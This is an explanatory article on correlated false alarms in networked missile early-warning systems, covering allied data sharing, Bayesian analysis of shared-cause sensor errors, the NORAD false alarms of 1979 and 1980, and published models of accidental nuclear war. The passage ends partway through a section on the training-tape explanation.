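# Correlated false alarms across networked automated early-warning systems

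## How early-warning systems work and how nations connect them

An early-warning system consists of the sensors, computers, communication links and staff that detect an attack and alert those who must respond. The United States began building ground radars in the 1950s to detect Soviet bombers. Ballistic missiles, which travel between continents in about half an hour, later became the main concern. The systems also detect aircraft, cruise missiles and, increasingly, drones. Several nations operate their own system, and many more receive data from an ally's.

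Every early-warning system produces false alarms, meaning reports of an attack or a hostile object when there is none. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, had serious ones in 1979 and 1980, and a Soviet satellite system produced another in 1983. Staff usually catch a false alarm by checking a second sensor, which shows nothing. That check fails if the second sensor is wrong at the same time. Correlated false alarms occur together more often than they would by chance, and they are dangerous because each seems to confirm the others. Nations now share warning data within seconds, so an error that once stayed inside one country's system can spread to several.

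### One launch through the chain

On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces fired four SS-N-6 submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. The launch set off one of only four high-level US alerts of its kind in 1979 and 1980, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators for the Senate Armed Services Committee. The report's description of the warning chain is old, but the steps still happen in the same order.

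Infrared satellites are the first to detect a missile, from the heat of its exhaust, and computers compare that heat with the recorded signatures of earlier launches. A long-range missile's motors burn for roughly three to five minutes, so the satellites can detect this heat only early in the flight. A ground station uses the data to work out where the missile started and roughly where it is heading. Because the heading is imprecise at this stage, the computers project a "threat fan", the area in which the missile might come down. One of the four Kuril missiles produced an unusual fan, so a routine observation became a possible threat.

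Ground radars next bounce radio waves off the missile, which can confirm or contradict the satellite's warning. The rule of checking a warning with sensors that rely on different physics is known as dual phenomenology. In 1980 the coastal Pave Paws radars were meant to detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch. The northern radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes later, and another radar, PARCS, would track them near the end of their flight.

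The reports then go to a fusion centre, which combines data from several sensors into one assessment. For North America this was NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The warning network also included three other command posts, which were Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. Data from the satellites and Pave Paws went directly to all four. Data from every other sensor went only to NORAD, which analysed it and sent the results to the others. A duty officer in Nebraska could therefore check NORAD's analysis of a submarine launch against the sensor data, but had to rely on NORAD's analysis for what the northern radars had found.

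An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes from launch to impact, the one firm figure in the public version of Hart and Goldwater's report. Submarine missiles could arrive sooner, and the senators assumed that these would destroy many of the radars and command posts. If, for example, the northern radars confirmed an intercontinental launch ten minutes after it happened, the remaining twenty would have to cover the assessment, the president's briefing, a decision, and the transmission of any order. Bomber crews also need some of that time to take off, so the military starts moving aircraft before anyone is sure of an attack.

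*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes the network of 2011, using an instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. By then a newer satellite constellation, the Space-Based Infrared System, reported through a control station at Buckley in Colorado. Radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England supplied the second kind of evidence.

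### Why a sensitive sensor must raise false alarms

The satellites have to distinguish a missile from sun glare, aurora, fires and everything else that is hot. Engineers do this by setting a detection threshold, so that the system reports only signals stronger than that level.

A simplified example shows how the choice of threshold trades missed missiles against false alarms. Suppose the sensor reduces each look at a patch of ground to one number. Background alone gives numbers in a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a real missile gives numbers with the same spread around 5. With the threshold at 3, a missile falls below it 2.3% of the time, and background rises above it 0.13% of the time. Missing one missile in 44 is hardly acceptable, so the operator lowers the threshold to 2. Misses drop to 0.13%, but the false-alarm rate climbs to 2.3%. If the sensor takes 10,000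 looks a day, false alarms rise from about 13 a day to about 230.

Better equipment can reduce both misses and false alarms. If a missile's numbers centre on 6, a threshold of 3 keeps both rates at 0.13%. Requiring several detections in a row along a plausible path has a similar effect but takes longer. For a given sensor and delay, however, lowering the threshold to reduce misses increases false alarms. Under the Strategic Command instruction, each warning role has an adjustable rate of mistaken reports, but, in a passage quoted by Hayes, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Because attacks almost never happen, nearly every report of one will be false wherever the threshold is set.

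### The three conferences

People have to sort out what the sensors pass on. In 1980, US command posts did this by telephone, in three formal stages. The counts below are Hart and Goldwater's and cover January 1979 through June 1980.

| Conference | Who joined | Purpose | Times called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts | To judge whether the data showed a threat to North America | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
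| Threat assessment | More senior officers as well, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | To determine the nature of the threat and order first steps to protect forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | To deal with a threat that had persisted | 0 |

NORAD's commander ended a missile display conference by deciding whether there was a threat. The 147 possible threats averaged nearly two a week, and almost all went no further than this conference. None of the four threat assessment conferences involved an attack. One followed the Kuril launch, and another came after a radar in Oregon mistook a spent rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile. The other two originated in NORAD's own equipment. In November 1979 simulated data entered its computer system by mistake, and in June 1980 a bad chip in a communications computer produced false signs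 of an attack.

These numbers show that the screening worked in those eighteen months but relied heavily on officers who had seen hundreds of harmless cases and expected the next one to be harmless too. By 2011 the instruction referred to a "National Event" and a "National Threat" conference, so at least some of the names had changed. Hayes found no current public count of the events staff dismiss each day. The load has certainly grown. On an uneventful shift, staff at Buckley may detect six to 20 missiles, and in recent wars combatants have fired hundreds in a day.

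### Who receives whose data

Canada is the ally most closely connected to the US system. NORAD belongs to both countries, and its commander validates warnings and sends them to both governments. Britain hosts one of the radars, at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, and the instruction lists Britain's Space Operations Coordination Centre among the recipients of US strategic warning, along with the president and the Canadian government. Other allies connect through the regional US commands. In 2011 the US Army had mobile ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan that received data directly from the satellites and passed warnings to nearby forces.

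The most developed exchange among several nations covers North Korean missile launches. Until 2023 the United States shared missile data with Japan and South Korea separately, because relations between the two were too strained for a direct link. In a joint statement published on 19 December 2023, the three governments announced that a real-time mechanism was fully active (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2023). It shares the launch site, flight path and point of impact around the clock, as Choi reported in *US, Asian allies launch system to track North Korea missiles in real-time*. The data come together at a US Indo-Pacific Command centre in Hawaii, which connects to the command systems of US forces in both countries, according to Yang in *South Korea, US, and Japan to Share North Korean Missile Information*.

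Much of the benefit of linking sensors comes from their different positions. A South Korean official told Yang that his country's sensors are strong on a missile's ascent and Japan's on its descent. Combining their data gives a fuller track, which is a system's running record of one object, with its position, speed, number and identity. But the sensors' positions also limit cross-checking, because where only one country's radars cover part of the flight, the other two have to trust its data.

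In March 2026 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, publicly named Kusong as the site of a North Korean uranium enrichment plant, and Washington responded by restricting some of the intelligence it gave Seoul. Kim (2026), in *U.S. North Korea Intelligence Sharing Limited to Missiles... Effectively Blocked*, a report for the broadcaster SBS, cited a South Korean military official who was saying by October that Washington shared only missile data, covering signs of preparation before a launch and altitude, range and speed after it. South Korea's spy agency called the report completely untrue the next day, according to Yonhap's *Spy agency denies report US only shares intelligence on NK missiles* (2026). A senior official told Kim instead that the volume of intelligence had fallen because the wars in Ukraine and Iran had drawn American satellites away.

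These accounts conflict over how much else Washington withheld, but in all of them the missile data continued. When critics asked whether the limits had hampered Seoul's tracking of a launch on 25 June, the defence ministry replied that both countries had followed it in real time (IANS, *South Korea says closely coordinates with US after belated disclosure*, 2026). Kim's explanation is that missile data fall under a three-way arrangement that Washington cannot suspend alone. On 7 December 2026 South Korea's presidential office announced that intelligence sharing in general was almost back to normal (Attal, *South Korea says intelligence sharing with US nearly back to normal*, 2026). Ukraine has no such arrangement, and its president said that partners gave no advance warning of a Russian missile strike on Kyiv that October (UA.News, *How do missile early-warning systems work*, 2026).

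On NATO's eastern flank, warning systems mostly track aircraft and drones, and the aim is a single air picture that many nations contribute to and use. Allies have run Eastern Sentry, an operation focused on protecting airspace, there since September 2025, according to OSW's *Arctic Sentry* (2026). The operation connects sensors, command systems and weapons across the alliance, according to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO’s Eastern Sentry strengthens air defence posture on eastern flank*. A NATO air operations centre at Uedem in Germany directs the air defences of several countries in exercises over the Baltic region.

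US commanders want to go further and build a "kill web", in which one nation's sensor can supply the target for another nation's weapon. In a conference speech, Major General Christopher Norrie called for "One kill web, nation-to-nation across the eastern flank" (Adamowski, 2026, *US Army, European allies weaving ‘nation-to-nation kill web’ on NATO’s eastern flank*). *US Army officials want unique ‘data backbone’ to power NATO eastern defense* (Adamowski, 2026) describes a planned system that would let allies share data freely while each keeps control of its own operations. The web is still a plan, with the first counter-drone capability due in 2027. If it works as the commanders hope, a wrong track could cross a border and reach a weapon crew faster than it can today.

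Less is public about Russia's links. Russia has operated a missile-warning radar near Hantsavichy in Belarus since the early 2000s, and the two countries agreed in 2009 to form a joint regional air-defence system. In October 2019 Vladimir Putin said that Russia was helping China build a missile-attack warning system, but this does not establish that the two countries share live data. Russia and China also agreed in 2009 to notify each other of certain launches, and extended the agreement in 2020, but advance notice of a test is not a shared sensor feed.

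### Three forms in which data cross a border

An allied report, meaning warning data from another nation's system, may be a raw measurement, a track or a conclusion, and its form affects the receiver's ability to catch a mistake. The US Army's mobile ground stations handled all three. They received satellite data by direct downlink. They could also put missile data onto Link 16, the radio network that NATO members and partners use to exchange tactical information, and they took part in spoken launch reports.

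A raw measurement is what the sensor recorded, such as the brightness and direction of an infrared source at a given second or the delay and strength of a radar echo. The receiving nation can process it with its own software, apply its own threshold, and compare it with data from its own sensors. It therefore has a fair chance of noticing if the sender's computer has mistaken a sunlit cloud for a launch. It is much less likely to find a fault in the sensor itself, because the raw data already contain the resulting error. Raw data also use more bandwidth than processed data and reveal more about the sensor's capabilities, which gives governments a reason to withhold them.

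A track is a set of measurements that the sender has already grouped as coming from one object. The receiver can still test whether the object moves as a missile or an aircraft could, extend its path back to a launch point and forward to an impact point, and turn its own radar to the predicted position. It generally cannot undo the grouping, and a track that wrongly joins echoes from two aircraft may look perfectly smooth. The receiver also cannot tell which sensors contributed unless the message includes provenance, the record of which sensor a report came from and which centres have handled it.

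Sharing only a conclusion gives the receiver the least information. The spoken format in the Strategic Command instruction includes the reporting unit's call sign, whether there was one launch or several, the country of origin and, where the regional command requires it, the areas at risk. The receiver can confirm the speaker's identity, ask for a repeat and check its own sensors. But it cannot tell how strong the signal was or where the sender had set its threshold, so a marginal detection sounds the same as an unmistakable one.

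The Pacific mechanism mixes these forms. A flight path is a track, while an impact point is a calculation that depends on the sender's assumptions about the missile. Public descriptions of the mechanism do not mention raw measurements. The need for speed favors sending conclusions, which are short and ready to act on, but they leave the receiver with few ways to test them.

### Two American standards for a warning

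A receiver's trust in a US conclusion should also depend on the rule under which an operator released it. Strategic Command's instruction SI 534-16, dated 26 September 2011, sets two such rules. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 through a freedom-of-information request, and its director, Hayes, published his analysis in July 2026. He cautions that later rules may have superseded the instruction, so it is better evidence of how the United States designed its warning system than of current procedure.

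Strategic warning concerns attack on North America and supports decisions about nuclear forces. It must be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous", with little room for error. Theatre warning concerns shorter-range missiles aimed at forces and allies within one region, where flight times are brief. Commanders there chose "assured" warning, which puts the fastest possible report ahead of an unambiguous one and accepts more false reports as a result. "Assured" means only that a warning will come, and that warning may be false.

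In peacetime a theatre operator had to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a launch message went out. In a crisis or war the site commander could cut this to one. That could remove the safeguard against accidental release when a false report would do the most harm, though this is also when seconds matter most to people who need to reach shelter. The Missile Warning Center heard spoken launch reports at the same time as the forces in the region and then had to establish whether the event was real. A unit that had sent a false report had to cancel it at once by data message and by voice.

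The two standards had separate channels but relied on the same satellites and control station. Hayes points out that a sensor fault or a wrong setting at a shared ground station could affect the fast theatre warning and the careful strategic one together. He also argues that regional events may now pass within seconds or minutes into a centralised global system, whereas the looser regional commands of the 1980s would have damped an error. The instruction documents the shared equipment, but Hayes infers the danger of rapid spread from the design and cites no incident in which it happened.

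Allies can find this difficult in practice because both kinds of warning come from the same trusted source. When a Japanese or South Korean officer receives a regional launch report from a US unit, the unit may have deliberately released it early, expecting to cancel some such reports. If the officer's own centre passes it on as a confirmed launch, the next recipient cannot know that the US unit accepted a higher risk of error to send the report sooner.

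## How much agreement between warning sensors proves

When two sensors report the same attack, a false alarm becomes less likely, but how much less depends on whether a single fault could have produced both reports. Agreement is strong evidence when the sensors' errors are independent, but the second alarm adds little to the first if one bad chip or wrong setting can set off both.

### The weight of one alarm and of two

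The calculation starts from the prior probability, which is the chance of an attack before any alarm sounds. It is easier to work with prior odds, the chance of an attack divided by the chance of no attack. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is how many times more probable a report is if there is an attack than if there is none. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, combines the two:

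odds after the report = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Dividing the resulting odds by the odds plus one gives a probability.

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose the prior chance of an attack in a given hour is 1 in a million. Each of two sensors detects 95% of attacks, and each raises a false alarm in 1 hour in 1,000. One alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.001, or 950. It raises the odds from 0.000001 to 0.00095, so the chance of an attack is still only about 1 in 1,050.

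Suppose both sensors raise an alarm in the same hour. If their errors are independent, a false alarm in one makes a false alarm in the other no more likely, and the likelihood ratios multiply to 902,500. The odds of attack rise to 0.9, a probability of 47%.

The figures imply an average of one attack every million hours (about 114 years), which both sensors would detect nine times in ten. They also imply an average of one hour in that period when both sensors raise a false alarm by coincidence. A double alarm is therefore about as likely to be a coincidence as an attack.

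### What a shared cause does to the answer

Real sensors have some errors in common. The shared-cause fraction, β, is the share of a sensor's false alarms that also strike the other sensors. If q is each sensor's chance of a false alarm in an hour, the chance that both are false together is

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 0.001 and β at 0.1, a shared cause sets off both sensors with probability βq, or 1 in 10,000. The squared term, which covers two unrelated faults that coincide, adds less than 1 in a million. The total is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than for independent errors. The likelihood ratio of a double alarm drops to about 8,950, and the chance of an attack given a double alarm falls from 47% to about 0.9%. Over the same 114 years, there would be about 100 false double alarms for one real attack.

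| Sensors raising an alarm | Chance of attack, independent errors | Chance of attack, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Two | 47% | 0.89% |
| Three | 99.9% | 0.85% |

A third sensor exposed to the same shared cause barely changes the result. When the first two are both wrong, a shared cause is nearly always responsible, so the third is also wrong more than 99% of the time. The officers would therefore expect its alarm whether or not the attack was real. The chance of an attack even falls slightly, because the third sensor would miss a real attack 5% of the time, while in this simplified model the shared fault always triggers it.

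Adding more such sensors doesn't help much either, because the chance that they are all wrong together never drops below βq. However many of them raise an alarm, the chance of an attack never exceeds about 1%. An alarm from a third sensor whose errors are independent of the first two would raise that chance from 0.9% to about 89%. An engineer who wants more certainty should therefore look for a sensor that shares less with the existing ones, even if it is less accurate.

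Even small values of β matter. If only 1% of false alarms are shared, a double alarm means a 7.6% chance of attack. If 0.1% are shared, shared causes and coincidence produce false double alarms equally often, and the chance of attack is 31%. Operators would find it hard to prove that β is so low. If they had seen 100 false alarms and none had affected two sensors, they could say with 95% confidence only that β was below about 3%, and at 3% a double alarm still means less than a 3% chance of attack. The historical records are poorer than this example assumes. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or communications device might send out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept a record of such events before June 1980.

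Dual phenomenology keeps β low for errors inside the sensors, because a flash of light that looks like rocket exhaust to a satellite returns no radar echo. In *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Barrett explains that it does not stop errors that arise outside the sensors, such as a fault in the computers that relay their reports. Nor does it help when an event looks genuine to both kinds of sensor, such as the launch of another country's missile or of an American long-range missile carrying a conventional warhead. The sensors then correctly detect a missile, but officers can still mistake it for an attack.

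The prior probability of an attack matters as much as the sensors. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack in a given hour from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm gives a 49% chance of attack, and two alarms with β at 0.1 give 90%. The same shared fault that officers could safely dismiss in a quiet month would then look almost like proof of an attack.

Nobody can measure that prior, since no such attack has ever happened. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study published by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, treats this as a central difficulty. The evidence behind the probabilities is thin, so decision-makers must allow for doubt about the figures as well as about the attack. The calculation is still useful for comparing warning systems, since a change in β changes the answer by a similar factor whenever an attack is unlikely.

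### What the alarm counts show

The nearest thing to real data is the number of telephone conferences that US command posts held. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine missile display conferences and 78 to evaluate possible threats, according to Hart and Goldwater. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 evaluations. Barbara Marsh, a US Navy lieutenant, later obtained a longer series from NORAD for her master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985).

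| Year | Routine display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Marsh gives three reasons, other than less reliable equipment, why possible threats rose almost sixfold in six years. More sensitive sensors had come into service, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. There were no threat assessment conferences after 1980, partly because the procedure had also changed. By then, NORAD's commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site could not confirm a launch.

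Two of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 began with real objects, and they show how agreement between sensors can help or mislead. On 3 October 1979, the Oregon radar reported a falling rocket body as a missile, an event also included in the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. A satellite that looks for hot exhaust should have found no matching launch, so checking one kind of sensor against the other would help. During the Soviet exercise of March 1980, though, both kinds of sensor could correctly detect the missiles, and their agreement would not show where the missiles were meant to land.

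The other two conferences began with errors in computer equipment that handled data from many sensors. Four events are far too few to estimate β, but half of them came from shared equipment, so assuming that β is zero is hard to defend.

### Alarms that overlap by chance

False alarms can also coincide by chance, without a common cause. How often this happens depends on how many alarms occur and how long each stays unresolved. Suppose each of the 78 possible threats of 1979 took 5 minutes to resolve. An alarm would then have been open for 390 of the year's 525,600 minutes. Each alarm would have had a 390 in 525,600 chance of starting while another was open, so the expected number of overlaps would have been 78 × 390 ÷ 525,600, or about 0.06 a year, which is about one every 17 years.

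Ten times as many alarms would bring a hundred times as many overlaps, because ten times as many alarms would start and there would be ten times as many minutes in which a start would cause an overlap. With the same 5 minutes per alarm, NORAD's 255 possible threats in 1983 imply about 0.62 overlaps a year. That is nearly eleven times the earlier figure, from a little over three times as many alarms.

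Most such overlaps would be harmless, because two alarms reinforce each other only if they point to roughly the same launch site and target, and random ones seldom would. If a shared cause had also set off a second sensor in a tenth of the 78 alarms in 1979, there would have been about eight double alarms that year, and these would have been much more likely than random overlaps to agree on site and target.

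People can nevertheless connect unrelated events. In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, the political scientist Paul Bracken describes a case from the night of 5 November 1956. Britain and France were attacking Egypt, and Moscow had just strongly warned both countries. Within hours, the US military headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet MiG fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. Each report made the others more believable, especially since only Soviet MiGs could reach a bomber flying that high. General Andrew Goodpaster at the White House reportedly feared that the news might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes.

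The reported jets were swans. The MiGs were an escort, smaller than reported, for Syria's president, who was returning from Moscow. The bomber had come down because of a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise. Bracken concludes that officers took the timing of these events as evidence that they were connected. He considers a single failure very unlikely to cause a war in peacetime, because the system has so many checks. He is more worried about several errors during an alert, when staff are handling many reports and some usual checks no longer apply.

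### Models of war by false alarm

In the 1980s researchers began to estimate how often false alarms might lead to a nuclear launch. The risk depends heavily on a government's launch policy. Under launch on warning, leaders may fire after one kind of sensor reports an attack. Under launch under attack, they wait until satellites and radars agree. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared these two policies with the slower options of launching after a fuller assessment of the attack or only after impact. Their method calculates the chance of an accidental strike under each policy and the chance of being unable to respond to a real one. A policy that reduces one risk tends to increase the other.

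Marsh's thesis contains the most optimistic estimate. She started from the six threat assessment conferences in the NORAD data and assumed one serious false alarm a year. With launch on warning, she concluded, one such alarm could be enough, so an accidental launch might come in as little as a year if the president chose to act on it. With launch under attack, two sensors would have to be wrong at once. She counted two false alarms as overlapping if they began within 27 minutes of each other, since a long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a launch order takes about three to carry out. The chance of this is 27 minutes out of the 525,600 in a year, or about 1 in 19,467, so at one alarm a year the expected wait is at least 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, with a window of 9 minutes, it is 58,400 years.

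These very long waits depend on Marsh's stated assumption that the two systems fail independently. If β were 0.1, one serious false alarm a year would mean a shared one every ten years. Even if only one false alarm in a thousand struck both systems, the wait would be about 1,000 years. Marsh also wrote that the sensor site had no sign of a launch in any of the six cases, but according to Hart and Goldwater, one conference began with a report from the radar itself and another with real missiles. Her calculation is a poor estimate of how rarely two sensors would be wrong together, though it is a good estimate of how rarely unrelated alarms would coincide.

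Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, reached a far more alarming figure. They modelled the steps between an alarm and a launch and found that short-flight missiles would leave leaders almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning. They argued that both superpowers expected to do so in a serious crisis. Under launch on warning, they concluded from NORAD's data, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

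In this kind of model, the danger comes from an ordinary alarm that staff fail to resolve before leaders must decide, so the result depends heavily on how much time they have. At the 1982 rate of 218 possible threats a year, a 30-day crisis would bring about 18. Suppose that staff resolve each one in 3.5 minutes on average, with a few taking much longer. The chance that at least one is still unresolved at its deadline is about 6% if leaders have 20 minutes to decide, and over 99% if they have 3 minutes. The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler lists Wallace and colleagues' best guesses for the United States under launch on warning, which are close to 20 minutes for land-based missiles and 3 minutes for submarine missiles.

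Marsh had already criticised an earlier version of the model, by Sennott and Crissey. They counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, although NORAD's staff settled nearly all of these before any senior officer had to make a decision. They also assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if an alarm lasted too long. Marsh objected that people decide at each step, and that a president would be reluctant to act on one kind of sensor. Her objection weakens the 50% figure as a forecast of war, but it applies less to the finding that, when decision times are very short, many ordinary alarms would still be unresolved at the deadline.

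### The 2013 fault tree

The most complete public model is in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). It uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted outcome, here a US or Russian launch in response to a mistaken warning, back to the combinations of events that could lead to it. The model multiplies the probabilities of events that must all occur and adds the rates of events that would each be enough alone.

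In calm periods, a launch requires three steps. A false alarm must reach the level of a threat assessment conference, staff must then promote it to a missile attack conference with the president, and the leader must decide to fire. In a crisis the model adds another route, because an ordinary alarm that staff fail to resolve in time also counts as serious. A small further branch covers a nuclear terrorist attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other. The program drew 10,000 sets of inputs from ranges like these:

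| Input | Range used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russia crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Possible threats a year, each country | One of seven values from 43 to 255 | NORAD counts, 1977–83 |
| Threat assessment conferences a year, each country | 0 or 2 | NORAD counts, 1977–83 |
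| Average time to resolve an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | Earlier models |
| Chance that a leader launches, calm period | One in three on average | One case, in 1995, with no launch |
| Chance that a leader launches, crisis | Anything from 0 to 100% | No cases |

The average estimate was a 2% chance of such a launch each year, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. In a second version, leaders never launched on a false alarm outside a crisis, and the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%, with a range of 0.001% to 5%. Crises therefore accounted for about half of the risk in the main version, although with average inputs the two countries were in crisis only about 0.16% of the time. Barrett and colleagues found that the result depended most on decision times, the number of serious alarms, the mix of land-based and submarine missiles, and the chance that a leader would launch.

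That last input, "one in three", comes from a single case. In 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a submarine-launched missile, and Russia's leadership decided against a launch. The model uses a formula that starts by treating every probability as equally likely and lowers its estimate with each harmless event. After 74 serious alarms with no promotion, it gives an average chance of 1 in 76 that staff will promote the next. Multiplied by one in three, this implies that each serious alarm in calm times has about a 1 in 230 chance of ending in a launch. That figure reflects how little can be learned from a short run of harmless events, and it doesn't account for what officers saw on their screens.

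Under the same formula, reducing the assumed alarm rate lowers the risk by a smaller proportion, because the model then has less evidence from harmless alarms that staff reject them.

Barrett and colleagues assume that false alarms arrive independently and at a constant rate, and that US figures also describe Russia. They do not calculate how often two kinds of sensor would be wrong together. Their count of serious alarms includes the computer faults of 1979 and 1980, so their model reflects the shared causes that occurred in those years, but not any that came later, such as a new link between warning systems. Because NORAD stopped releasing false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s, they also have to assume that the rates of 1977 to 1983 still held decades later. A crisis may well increase the alarm rate, since both sides would be moving forces and watching more closely. The rate of overlapping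 alarms would then increase with the square of the alarm rate.

Two checks on the model give it only weak support. The absence of any such war between 1975 and 2012 would rule out, at 95% confidence, only an annual risk above 8%. Barrett and colleagues also note that their median is close to the roughly 1% a year that Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, had estimated for the failure of nuclear deterrence from all causes. Some agreement between the models is unsurprising, because they took their crisis rate partly from Hellman and their decision times from Wallace and colleagues. Hellman's figure also covers more routes to war than theirs.

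### Would anyone launch on one kind of sensor?

The most important assumption in a crisis is whether a country would launch on warning. Marsh wrote in 1985 that the United States had no such policy. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries require two kinds of sensor in normal times and may accept one in a crisis, though they acknowledge that analysts disagree about this. Their main evidence comes from the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who reported that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (advance information about an enemy's intentions), and that any two could justify a high-confidence warning. In a severe crisis, intelligence would already suggest an attack, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough to justify that warning.

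In the illustrative arithmetic, intelligence affects the prior probability of an attack. Even if it raised that probability a thousandfold, the probability after one alarm would be only about 49%, well short of high confidence. Blair also reported that NORAD was prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor in a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. Under this rule, some equipment failures would have counted as confirmation of an attack.

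Others question whether any government needs to decide so quickly. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues from published data on missile accuracy and silo strength that enough American missiles would survive a first strike to make an early launch unnecessary. If so, the president could wait for nuclear explosions to confirm an attack before launching. A false alarm involves no explosions, so the models would then give a far lower risk, whatever the value of β.

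Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the June 1980 alarms directly, saw much less danger than the modellers did. They wrote that "in no way" could anyone say that the United States had come close to nuclear war. They found that the equipment had produced false information, but people had evaluated it correctly at every step. The senators considered the order for bomber crews to start their engines a prudent way to protect the aircraft, because senior military and civilian leaders would have had to make many further decisions before an attack.

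The senators' judgement is persuasive for the incidents they studied, which happened in peacetime and which officers could check against sensors that showed nothing. It does not contradict the models' higher figures for a crisis, when staff would have stronger reasons to believe an alarm and less time to check it. The senators also noticed confusion in the command posts after staff recognised the data as false, and they asked whether the same staff could have dealt with a real attack that followed a false alarm.

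## Errors in shared computers and lines: the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

The equipment errors behind the threat assessment conferences of November 1979 and June 1980 each reached several command posts within minutes. The posts all saw the same false attack in November but different ones in June, because the two errors entered the system at different points.

NORAD's computer network, known as 427M, gathered the sensors' data and produced a picture of any attack. It sent this picture by one route to the screens in NORAD's own command post and by another to a minicomputer called a communications multiplexer, which turned the figures into messages for the other three American command posts and Canada's headquarters in Ottawa. The direct lines from the satellites and the Pave Paws radars bypassed NORAD's computers.

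### Simulated missiles on live screens

At 8:50 a.m. on 9 November 1979, officers at all four American command posts saw a full-scale Soviet missile attack on their displays, according to Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), which accompanies a set of declassified records, reports that NORAD alerted its interceptors and ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, also took off, without President Jimmy Carter on board. A later Archive posting puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400.

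The fullest official account is a report to President Carter by Harold Brown, the defence secretary. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded it to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was a simulation, so they followed the procedures for a mass raid. Meanwhile the duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

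Within 60 seconds, officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon had used their direct lines to compare NORAD's picture with the sensors' own data, and had noticed contradictions that a real attack could not have produced. The satellites were working normally but had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had found no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. The officers needed to know that the sensors were working, because a broken sensor would also have detected nothing. NORAD's own staff began to notice the same contradictions after about a minute.

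Brown told Carter that the conference had judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way eight minutes after the arrival of the test data, which flowed for three minutes. The fighters took off because of this data, though officers at two other posts had begun to doubt it within a minute.

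Brown explained that the system had automatically sent the false warning to command centres in Canada and the United Kingdom as well as the United States, as it did with such warnings. Britain had its own radar at Fylingdales, but Hart and Goldwater list direct satellite and Pave Paws lines only for the four American posts. An allied officer without such a line would probably have phoned NORAD for confirmation, but for the first minute NORAD's staff were seeing the same false attack.

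Accounts differ on how far nuclear forces reacted. Wright (2015) wrote in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft moved and no nuclear force raised its alert level. Brown had a motive to reassure the president, but his account is the better evidence because he made this specific claim in a secret document within two weeks of the event. Wright's description of the bomber crews also fits June 1980 more closely.

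### The training-tape story

Wright also repeated the best-known explanation, that a technician put a training tape into a NORAD computer by mistake. Newspapers printed this version within days, based on Pentagon briefings. UPI (2019) gives a simpler version, in which NORAD's systems registered a missile launch drill as a real attack.

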